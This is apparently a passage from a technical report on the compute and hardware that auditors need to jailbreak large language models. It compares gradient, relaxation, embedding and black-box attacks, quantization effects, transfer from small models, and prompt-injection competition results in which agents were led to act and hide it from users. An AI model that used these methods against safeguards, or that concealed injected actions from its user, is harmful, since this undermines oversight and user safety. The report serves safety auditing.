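A continuous relaxation replaces GCG's token-by-token search by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to 1. The program can then adjust every position at once by following the gradient. After each adjustment, it picks the token with the largest weight at each position and runs one forward pass to test the resulting text.

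Earlier attempts at this mostly failed, because a mixture of tokens that works well often turns into a text that works poorly. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, reduced the problem by limiting how evenly the mixture's weights can spread over many tokens. On Vicuna-7B, their method ran 28.2 steps per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG. After 60 seconds per request, it had succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%. Each step achieves less than a GCG step, so the overall saving was at most about tenfold. The timings are averages over 25 requests attacked in parallel on one 40 GB card. A tester whose card is nearly filled by the model's own weights could not run so many at once.

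A later comparison was less favourable to the method of Geisler and colleagues. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on five models with about 7 billion parameters, using one 48 GB card. By the paper's stricter measure, Geisler's method did worse than GCG on all five models, narrowly on Vicuna (18.5% against 21%) and widely on Falcon (19% against 45.5%). Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of Geisler's method because the original code was not public. They also gave each method the same number of steps, which favours GCG because each of its steps takes far more computation.

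Biswas and colleagues developed their own relaxation, which multiplies the weights by a factor at each step instead of adding to them. It beat GCG on four of the five models by the same measure and finished faster than every other method in the comparison.

Relaxation attacks ultimately produce real text, so they test the same threat as GCG. But when one fails, the tester can't tell whether the model was robust to the attack or a successful mixture of tokens stopped working when the program converted it to text.

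### Embedding-space attacks

The attack is much easier if it doesn't have to produce a text prompt. Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding-space attack can change these numbers to any values, including ones that match no token.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that its soft prompt attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds per attack, while GCG took more than 1,300. The soft prompt attack succeeded on every request with all five models compared, including two with a strong defence called circuit breaking, and also with Llama 3 70B. The paper uses a generous definition of success, counting an attack as successful if any of 20 checks during the search found a harmful answer, but the difference in speed is about a thousandfold.

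The memory saving is much smaller because the attack still needs memory for the weights and a backward pass. It saves only the memory used to test candidates.

An attacker can't type adjusted embeddings into a chat window or hide them in a web page. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each embedding with the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. The attack therefore tests what someone can do with the weights, which makes it a low-compute substitute for some tampering tests. Nine rounds of adjusting a single set of embeddings matched the 88.8% success rate of 50 rounds of fine-tuning.

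An attack that always succeeds can reveal what a model still knows, though it can't show which of two models has better safeguards. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its makers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of questions about the books correctly without the attack and 30.9% with it. The original Llama 2 scored 34.5%.

### Searching without gradients

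Some searches use only forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which builds the attack text one token at a time. It samples likely next tokens from the target model, scores each extended text by how probable it makes the target answer, and keeps the best few. Because the tokens come from the model's predictions, the text is more readable than GCG's and harder for a gibberish filter to catch.

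In one minute on a 48 GB GPU, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests against Vicuna-7B, and GCG on 58%. With two minutes, BEAST reached 96% and GCG 92%. On Llama-2-7B, BEAST succeeded on 9% in one minute and 12% in two. GCG did even worse in that time, so a test limited to a minute or two would have made Llama 2 look very robust. But in its original, much longer runs, GCG had reached 88% on the chat version of that model.

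Dropping the gradient saves little memory on short inputs. For Llama 3.1 70B, it removes 6.5 GB of activations but leaves 140 GB of weights. The practical advantage is simpler software, because BEAST needs only forward passes and token probabilities. A tester could adapt a standard program for serving models instead of writing a backward pass for a 4-bit model like Kimi K3.

A tester can also start with a search that needs less computing and use gradients only where that search fails. Wang and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, using TAP, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the attack. On MuSiQue, TAP succeeded 82% of the time, and using FlashRT on the failures raised this to 98%. The combination took 334 seconds on average, compared with 782 for FlashRT alone. On GovReport, TAP succeeded only 38% of the time, and the combination was slower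 than FlashRT alone.

### Taking more answers

Testers can also save computation by searching less for an attack input and checking more of the model's answers. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, but most attack studies judge only one answer at the end of the search.

Beyer and colleagues calculated that one step of GCG takes as many FLOPs as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens. For the other four attacks they studied, the figure ranges from 35 to 392 answers. The table shows the attacks' success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counts as successful if at least one answer is harmful. The cost column is the number of steps times 92, plus the number of answers.

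| GCG steps | Answers judged per request | Cost, in answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 46% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 250 | 1 | 23,001 | 37% |
| 250 | 50 | 23,050 | 79% |

Sampling 50 answers without any attack revealed more than sampling a single answer after 250 attack steps, and took less than a four-hundredth of the computation. After a full search, judging 50 answers instead of one added 0.2% to the computation and more than doubled the success rate. Across all the models and attacks they tried, Beyer and colleagues reached the same success rate with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs, or a success rate up to 37 percentage points higher with the same number. Taking the answers throughout the search instead of at the end made little difference.

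Well-defended models still required search even when many answers were sampled. Against a version of Llama 2 with deeper safety training, sampling 50 answers gave a success rate of 4% after five search steps and 52% after 250. GCG was the only one of the five attacks whose inputs clearly and consistently improved over time. It mostly reduced refusals and did not make the remaining answers more harmful.

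A sensible way to use a fixed budget is therefore to sample many answers first and save the gradient search for requests that the model still refuses. At the speed assumed earlier, running 500 steps of GCG on each of 50 requests takes about 53 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. Sampling 500 answers to each request would take about 0.6 GPU-hours at the same speed. Sampling would take longer in practice, because a GPU generates answers efficiently only when it generates many at once. If the model gave harmful answers to half the requests, the tester would need to run GCG on only the other 25.

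Judging many answers tests whether a model ever complies, rather than whether it usually does. This can change which model looks safer. With one answer after a full search, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B (20% against 37%), but with 50 answers it looked less safe (87% against 79%). Rare failures matter for a model with millions of users, so judging many answers is useful, but an audit has to state how many it judged.

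A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers also has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 50 such answers. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to avoid false alarms and checked it against human labels on part of the data. None of the models they tested had more than 10 billion parameters.

### What fits on one card or one server

A card with 24 GB can hold Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits and run any of these attacks on short inputs, as long as it tests candidates in small groups. FlashRT's smallest measured peak on this model was 24.0 GB, in a test on an agent that handles health records, so that test would not quite fit. Exact recomputation of activations should make room for inputs of about 10,000 tokens. With offloading, the same card could attack Llama 3.1 70B at full precision if the computer had about 160 GB of ordinary memory. But a desktop card may be only a tenth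 as fast as an H100. At that speed, 500 steps of GCG would take about 12 hours, and one run on each of 50 requests would take almost four weeks.

A single 80 GB card is enough to attack models with up to about 35 billion parameters on short inputs, or Llama 3.1 8B on a 32,000-token document with FlashRT. With offloading, the same card is enough to attack a 70-billion-parameter model in about two hours per request. Offloading makes sense for a researcher who owns one card and can't rent another, but anyone paying by the hour is better off renting two.

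A server with eight 80 GB cards has 640 GB of memory, enough for gradient attacks on 70-billion-parameter models with long documents. FlashRT would need only three of those cards. Kimi K2.6 takes up 594 GB, which would leave only 46 GB free on this server, but it fits on eight H200s.

Kimi K3, at 1,561 GB, does not fit on eight H200s, and the approximate methods don't help because they all need the full set of weights. With offloading, the server could keep about 1,000 GB on the cards and copy the other 560 GB from ordinary memory three times per step. If all eight connections ran at full speed, 500 steps would take about 45 minutes, compared with 6 minutes on 16 H200s. Each attack would cost about $33 in rent instead of $9, but an hour of debugging would cost $43 instead of $86, and the tester would not have to connect two servers.

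## Does an audit of a compressed model hold for the original?

Quantization rounds each of a model's weights to one of a small set of values, which take fewer bits to store. A 70-billion-parameter model can then fit on one GPU instead of two. But the rounded model differs slightly from the one the developer released, so the findings of an audit may not hold for the original.

### How rounding saves memory

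Take four weights: 0.12, −0.53, 0.70 and 0.31. A simple quantization program chooses a step size $s$ for the group, here 0.1, divides each weight $w$ by it, and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s) \qquad\qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

The codes $q$ are 1, −5, 7 and 3. Each code is one of the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7, so it fits in 4 bits. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by the step to get the rounded weights $\hat{w}$, which are 0.1, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Each is within 0.03 of the original weight.

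The software also has to store the step size, usually called the scale. If each group of 64 weights has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, these add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Smaller groups keep the weights closer to their original values but need more scales. The table's sizes for several common formats come from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). They apply when the program quantizes every weight, but many programs leave some parts at higher precision.

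| Format | Bits per weight, with scales | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 74 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5 | 5 GB | 44 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 39 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 4.3 GB | 37 GB |

Each 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B leaves about half of an 80 GB card free. The 8-bit version needs about 81 GB, including the activations for a short attack, which is slightly too much for one of these cards. It does fit on four RTX 3090s, which can't hold the original model.

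### Gradients through rounded weights

Rounding might seem to rule out a gradient-based attack. A rounding function is a staircase, flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and any gradient that passes back through it disappears. But the attack never passes through the rounding of the weights. The program rounded them once, before the attack began, and they stay fixed while the input changes. If the four weights in the example multiply four inputs, the result is

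$$z = 0.1\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.7\,x_3 + 0.3\,x_4$$

and the gradient with respect to the inputs is exactly 0.1, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The earlier formula for the input gradient of a whole layer works in the same way, with the rounded weights in place of the original ones. The attack is therefore exact for the compressed model, and any success against that model is real.

Standard software doesn't always allow this. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) attacked a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B whose fast integer routines could not compute gradients. They expanded the rounded weights back into a 16-bit format, confirmed that the values were identical to the last bit, and ran ordinary backpropagation on the copy. This gives the right gradients, but expanding the whole model in advance loses the memory saving, as with Kimi K3. QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning quantized models, expands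 one layer at a time instead.

Formats that also round the activations are harder to attack because activations depend on the input, so the gradient has to pass through the stepped rounding function. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls this effect gradient masking and warns that it creates a false sense of security, because the model resists simple gradient attacks but remains open to others. A common remedy is to round during the forward pass and ignore the rounding during the backward pass, which gives only an approximate gradient. GCG can work with approximate gradients, as FlashRT showed, and the forward passes that test its candidates still include the rounding. Testers can also keep the activations at 16 bits, if they accept a small difference from the model that users will run.

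### Does quantization change what a model refuses?

Kaya ran the most careful test so far, on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model answered the same prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits. In one setting, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it. In the other, each model answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening.

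At 4 bits, the models changed in different directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious and complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. But its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

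The size of the first effect is uncertain. The increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points when an AI judge labelled the answers and 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33) when Kaya labelled them. The length limit cut off many answers just as they began to comply, and the AI judge tended not to count those as harmful.

At 8 bits, none of the three models' rates changed significantly in the main comparisons. However, the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of the requests in the first setting, with about as many changing from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. A tester who compares individual answers from two versions will therefore find differences even when the overall refusal rate is the same.

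Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect by replacing the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of equal size. Over six such versions of each model, the average change was close to zero. Doubling the real errors made both effects larger, and reversing their signs moved the estimates in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was significant by itself. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the particular errors a quantization program makes, and the number of bits doesn't predict it.

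Different compression methods produced different results at the same bit width. AWQ, which uses sample texts to decide how to round, raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.8 points but hardly affected Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on ordinary computers, did not significantly change either model's compliance.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger effects. The study compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, another method that relies on sample texts. In seven of those, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points. By contrast, formats from Q4_K_M up to the 8-bit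 Q8_0 changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and did not overturn any of the dangerous cases.

The two studies got different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions had refusal rates 23 and 21 percentage points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ version showed no clear change, and the GPTQ version's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5 percentage points lower. Both may be right, since Kadadekar measured refusals of direct requests and the studies used separate compressed copies. But a tester who downloads a 4-bit version of a model could get either result.

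Agnihotri and colleagues add a warning about very small models. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B complied with 78% of a set of unsafe requests, compared with 57% for the original. However, 42% of the 4-bit model's answers were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3%, so much of the apparent loss of safety may come from broken text. For Qwen3-4B, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference of 13 prompts out of 300 that could easily be chance. The rise in its tendency to deceive, from 43% to 54%, is more convincing.

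The texts used for quantization may matter too. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests quantization with three kinds of data, from ordinary useful tasks to harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. Kaya, discussing earlier work, notes that someone can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Auditors are safer compressing the developer's files themselves than downloading a stranger's compressed copy.

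All these results come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which auditors rarely need to compress. Larger models usually lose less capability at 4 bits, but it is unclear whether their refusals are equally stable. This question matters most for models with 70 billion parameters.

### Do attacks carry over between precisions?

An attack developed on one version of a model may fail on another, even if both versions refuse equally often. PLeak, an attack that makes models reveal their hidden instructions, searched for its attack texts on 4-bit models, which cut memory use to about a quarter of what the GCG attack needs. In their paper on MARAGE, a later attack, Hu and colleagues report that this made PLeak's texts less effective against unquantized models that the search had not used. They give no measurements, and those models differed from the 4-bit ones in more than precision,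 so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from quantization.

Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) measured transfer in the opposite direction, from the original model to compressed versions, in *HarmLevelBench*. They attacked Vicuna-13B with 56 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand. Their attacks included PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request until it works, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

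| Attack | Original, attacked directly | AWQ version, attacked directly | AWQ version, with texts found on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 34% | 45% | not applicable |
| PAIR | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| GCG | 93% | 66% | 43% |

GCG carried over worst. Attack texts it developed on the original model succeeded on 43% of requests against the AWQ version, no more often than plain requests did. Against a GPTQ version, they succeeded on 48%, compared with 39% for plain requests. These results suggest the opposite of the claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that attacks developed at full precision often work better on quantized models than on unquantized ones.

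The middle column matters more to an auditor. Someone who had only the AWQ version and attacked it directly with GCG would have reported a success rate of 66%, when the original's was 93%. With plain requests, they would have understated the original's safety. An audit of a compressed copy can therefore overstate or understate the original's safety, even for one model. The sample is small, though, and the result depends on the judge. A GPT judge found full compliance in 63% of the transferred GCG attacks on the AWQ version, but in only 41% of the direct ones on the original.

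In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program called PrecisionDiff, which searches for text that the lower-precision version of a model answers and the higher-precision version refuses. They tested it with 50 harmful requests on four models of about 7 billion parameters each. Between 16-bit and 8-bit integer formats, the program found such a text for 99.5% of requests on average. It also succeeded for 84% of requests when the two versions used bfloat16 and float16, 16-bit formats that take up the same amount of memory, so these disagreements are not specific to compression.

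Ordinary attacks are less likely to produce texts that work on only one version of the model. In a comparison of the two 16-bit formats, standard GCG found such a text within 200 steps for 50% of requests on Vicuna-7B and 8% on Llama-2-7B. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that GCG tends to move past the narrow region where the two versions disagree, towards texts that work on both.

PrecisionDiff's success rates are probably too high, because it checked for typical refusal phrases instead of judging the content of the answers. Agnihotri and colleagues compared the two methods in an attack on the 4-bit Qwen3-4B. They searched for a single text that would make it comply with many requests while the original model refused, and tested the text on 426 new requests. When they counted refusal phrases, the 4-bit model appeared to comply 35 percentage points more often than the original. When they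 judged the content, the difference was 13.6 points, of which 8.2 were present without the attack. The text had mostly made the 4-bit model sound compliant. It also made the original more cautious, which accounts for most of the remaining 5.4 points.

### Models released at 4 bits

For some of the largest models, the 4-bit version is the original. The model card for Kimi K2.5, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, describes its 4-bit format as native. According to Nvidia's page on Kimi K3, Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. This method corrects the model based on answers it computes with rounded weights. Developers normally teach a model to refuse during supervised fine-tuning or later, so K3 presumably learned to refuse with its weights already rounded.

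An audit of K3's 4-bit weights tests the same model that users run, since nobody outside Moonshot AI has a more precise version. The usual doubt about whether a quantized model's results hold for the original therefore doesn't apply. Expanding the weights to 16 bits would not restore any lost precision.

The precision of activations is a smaller complication. K3 uses 8-bit activations, so its gradients have to be approximated. A tester can avoid this by running K3 with 16-bit activations, but should then repeat any successful attack with the 8-bit ones. The official Kimi K2.6 needs no approximation because it combines 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, according to *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, a page for a converted copy of the model.

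Auditors also can't reduce the memory these models need through quantization as easily as they can with other models. The hardware estimates for K3 already assume 4-bit weights, so going from 16 bits to 4 would not lower them.

Compressing a model further creates a different model. *GSQ* (2026) reduced most of Kimi K2.5's expert weights from 4 bits to 2. The model kept most of its performance in reasoning and coding but did worse on a set of difficult science questions. A third party has published *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*. At 2.5 bits per parameter, K3 would take up about 875 GB and fit on one eight-H200 server instead of two, halving the rent. But Kadadekar's results show that good scores in reasoning and coding do not establish that a model still refuses the same requests.

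Even another 4-bit version can differ from the official one. In August 2026, Nvidia released its own 4-bit version of K3 in the NVFP4 format. The converted copy of K2.6 also has 4-bit weights, but the conversion rounded them again into a new format and also rounded the activations to 4 bits. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.6 points. An audit of either copy would still need a comparison with Moonshot AI's files before it could count as an audit of the official model.

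### Checking the result on the original

An audit of a compressed model is valid without further checks if people use that version, and many do. To apply the findings to the original, the tester also has to run the original, but only briefly.

The simplest check is to take every attack that succeeded on the compressed model and run it on the original. This takes only forward passes. If the original also gives the forbidden answer, the finding holds for the original too, regardless of how the tester found the attack. If it refuses, the tester can report a weakness only in the compressed version.

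A second check compares how often the two versions comply. Both answer the same $n$ prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts where only the compressed version complies, and $c$ the number where only the original does. The difference in their compliance rates, and its approximate standard error if there is no real difference, are

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

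For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya found $b = 13$ and $c = 54$ among 400 prompts, a shift of −10.3 points with a standard error of about 2. A small audit would have missed it. If 18% of verdicts change, as they did for two of Kaya's models at 4 bits, an audit of 50 prompts has a standard error of 6 points, so only a shift of about 12 points or more could be distinguished from chance. With 400 prompts, the threshold is about 4 points.

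Generating ten answers to each of 400 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model should take less than an hour on two H100s and cost at most $9 at Nebius's October price.

It is harder to confirm that the original resists attack. If the attacks failed on the compressed version, the tester has no successful attacks to replay on the original. Even if the two versions have similar refusal rates, the original might still be easier to attack. In the Vicuna experiment, GCG did far better on the original than on the AWQ version, even though the original refused plain requests more often. The tester therefore needs to run the full gradient attack on the original for a random sample of requests. Ten attacks of 500 steps on a 70-billion-parameter model take about 11 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier and cost roughly $50, or perhaps twice that if the GPUs are idle half the time. If these attacks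 succeed about as rarely as they did on the compressed version, the larger audit of that version becomes more credible, although ten attacks can reveal only a large difference.

For testers who rent GPUs, these checks use up much of what quantization saves. A second H100 costs $4.50 an hour, so it is usually better to attack a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits from the start. Quantization is more useful to people who own a few smaller cards and can't rent. For them, 8 bits is a better choice than 4 if the model fits, since Kaya found no significant shift in refusals at 8 bits.

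Testers who can't run the original may want to replay their attacks on a hosted endpoint, but that only works if the host runs the model faithfully. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the team behind the Kimi models, reports widespread differences between the team's own service and copies run by other companies. The team published a set of checks for such copies, which took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The checks cover image reading, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools, but not refusals.

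## Can a smaller model or a hosted copy stand in for the full one?

There is a good argument that auditors can avoid most of the hardware problem by working on a small model, or on a copy of the large one that someone else runs. A tester with one GPU can use an 8-billion-parameter model to find attack texts, then send them to a hosted copy of Kimi K3. Any text that makes K3 give a forbidden answer is a real finding, provided the host runs the model faithfully. If the texts fail, the tester can have another language model rewrite them in response to K3's answers, or pay people to look for attacks. Many real attackers have no better access than this. Auditors also know how to work this way, since black-box access is typical of most current outside evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

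Developing an attack on a small model saves more hardware when the tester reuses the finished attack text, because trying that text on the large model takes only ordinary queries. If the tester instead reuses a search method that worked well on the small model, the search has to run again on the large one, and a method that uses gradients will need the large model's gradients.

### Moving attack texts to a larger model

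Attack texts sometimes work on models they were not made for. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used small models to write attacks on large ones. It also gives its own example of an attack transferring from a large model to a small one, in which a text that AutoDAN developed against a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama also worked on a model with 125 million parameters.

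The direction matters a great deal. The largest test comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In a public competition, 464 people planted instructions in emails, code and web pages that AI agents were processing. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful instruction and, in most scenarios, hide this from its user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

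Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally broken it worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. These rates are rough because some attacks failed when repeated on the same model. They may also overstate how well attacks transfer, since participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another.

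A model's resistance to attacks seems to depend more on its developer's training than on its size or general capability. The Qwen model has 235 billion parameters, so size does not explain why its attacks failed on Claude. General capability had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

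GCG's texts show the same pattern. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that texts developed on a Llama 3.2 model transferred better to a Qwen model with weaker safety training than texts developed on the Qwen model did to Llama. A tester should therefore develop attacks on the small model that is hardest to break. If the small model is easier to break than the target, texts developed on it will mostly fail on the target, and their failure will be only weak evidence that the target is safe.

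Similarity between the models also helps. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They took ten answers to each prompt and defined its strength on a model as the average score that an AI judge gave those answers. To measure similarity, they recorded each model's activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of links for two models, then

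$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

which is the share of links that the two models have in common. When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A tester can use this result to decide which texts to try first, but not to estimate how many will work. The result is also hard to use without the hardware to run the large model, because calculating the similarity requires that model's activations.

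However, a tester can make a small model more like the target. Angell and colleagues trained small models on a larger or different model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, adding some of the small model's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. Attacks developed on the retrained model then transferred better to the target. An endpoint can supply all the answers this method needs, so the method is probably the most promising way to use a small model against K3. But the largest target in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of K3's total.

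### Moving methods to a larger model

The evidence that attack methods transfer is stronger. In *Claudini*, published in March 2026, AI coding agents wrote new gradient-based attacks. Each agent started with 33 existing methods and their scores, then repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it on a GPU and examined the result.

The agents practised on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They had to find 15 input tokens that made the model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Because the target tokens were random, a method couldn't score well by exploiting something peculiar to harmful requests. Most of the progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings, and the agents had few new ideas.

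The researchers then ran the finished methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output a particular word instead of answering the user. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even though the researchers had tuned 25 of the earlier methods with 100 trials each. The agents had not practised on this model, its Llama 3 relatives or prompt injection. Making a model output one word is easier than getting a long harmful answer, but the comparison between methods is fair because they all had the same task and computing budget.

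Developing on small models saved a lot of computation. Running 100 versions on five targets each, with $10^{17}$ FLOPs per target, takes about 35 GPU-hours on a single card at the speed assumed earlier. The same development would have taken about 350 GPU-hours with the budget the researchers used for attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model.

The final test still had to run on Meta-SecAlign-70B itself. Each method was tested with 50 attacks of $10^{18}$ FLOPs each, which took about 35 more GPU-hours on hardware large enough for the full model. An auditor of K3 could likewise develop methods on a single GPU, but would still have to rent servers to attack the full model.

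### Estimating a large model's safety from a small one

Perhaps a tester could skip the large model by measuring the attack success rate on small models and extrapolating. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that GCG's success rate falls as models get larger. The table shows its results, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful requests | Requests for harmful code |
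|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The paper suggests that larger models are harder to search because their loss changes in more complicated ways. Its three models can't establish that, because they come from three companies and differ in training data, safety training and design as well as size. The largest one also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an attack that aims for a compliant opening may work poorly on it. On the coding requests, the 1-billion-parameter model was almost as easy to attack as the one half its size.

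The attack was also weak. To keep the computing manageable, the researchers used 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in all, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG. A search that stops too early will fail most often on the best-defended model, which could produce much of the decline. Such details can greatly change the results. *Sockpuppetting* lists published GCG success rates for Llama-2-7B on one set of harmful requests, and they range from 23.7% to 88%, a wider spread than the gap between the smallest and largest models in the table.

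Gradient attacks can work on models of 20 billion parameters. *Claudini* also reports attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a close relative of gpt-oss-20b that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An existing method derived from GCG made it classify 48% of a set of dangerous requests as safe, and an agent-written method reached 80%. These attacks aimed for an output that skipped the model's reasoning. Fooling a classifier is a different task from getting a harmful answer, so these rates are not comparable with the 4%, but they make it unlikely that size alone protected gpt-oss-20b.

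A better test compares models of different sizes from the same family. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this with the GCG attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They first used Pythia, a family of research models with no safety training, which they adapted to classify texts. When the models had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, however, the attack worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million.

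Howe and colleagues also attacked the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with harmful questions. From 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were consistently harder to break. The team thinks larger models learn more from the same safety training. The 2025 claim may therefore be right for safety-trained models within a family, although this evidence comes from only one. The team lacked the computing power to include Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter version.

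Meta-SecAlign shows the opposite trend. The agent-written methods that succeeded every time on the 70-billion-parameter version reached at most 92% on the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model got ten times the computing budget, but each step on it also takes about nine times as much computing, so the searches were of similar length. An auditor who tested only the small version would have thought the large one somewhat safer than it was. Because the trends go in both directions, nobody can infer K3's success rate from a model a few hundred times smaller.

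### Attacking without gradients

A hosted copy of the large model is enough if black-box attacks are as strong as gradient-based ones. Some of the best evidence that they are comes from *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), which tested five attacks on ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and counted the FLOPs each attack used. GCG, a gradient-based attack, succeeded 28% of the time on average. PRS, which makes random changes to the attack text and keeps those that help, succeeded 89% of the time and used less computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, PRS succeeded 97% of the time and GCG 10%.

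But PRS also puts the request inside a hand-written template designed to discourage refusals, while GCG only adds tokens to the end. *Claudini* includes a comparison without the template, in which every method had the same computing budget and had to force the model to produce random outputs. PRS did far worse than GCG in that test, with an average loss of 12.3 compared with 4.4. The best agent-written methods, which use gradients, got the loss down to 1.85. So gradients help a great deal in forcing a particular output. Auditors want to get past refusals, and a good template helps a great deal with that, which favours PRS, but they can also combine a template with a gradient search.

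Gradients don't always help, even within GCG. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares ordinary GCG with a version that proposes token swaps at random. In attacks on an agent built on a Qwen model, the random version did about as well and sometimes better. The work of Ciosek and colleagues on predicted gradients lacked this random control.

PRS and random-swap searches don't need a backward pass, but they do need token probabilities, which many hosted endpoints don't return. An auditor using such an endpoint has to rely on attacks that learn from the model's answers, such as PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt. PAIR succeeded only 13% of the time in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues.

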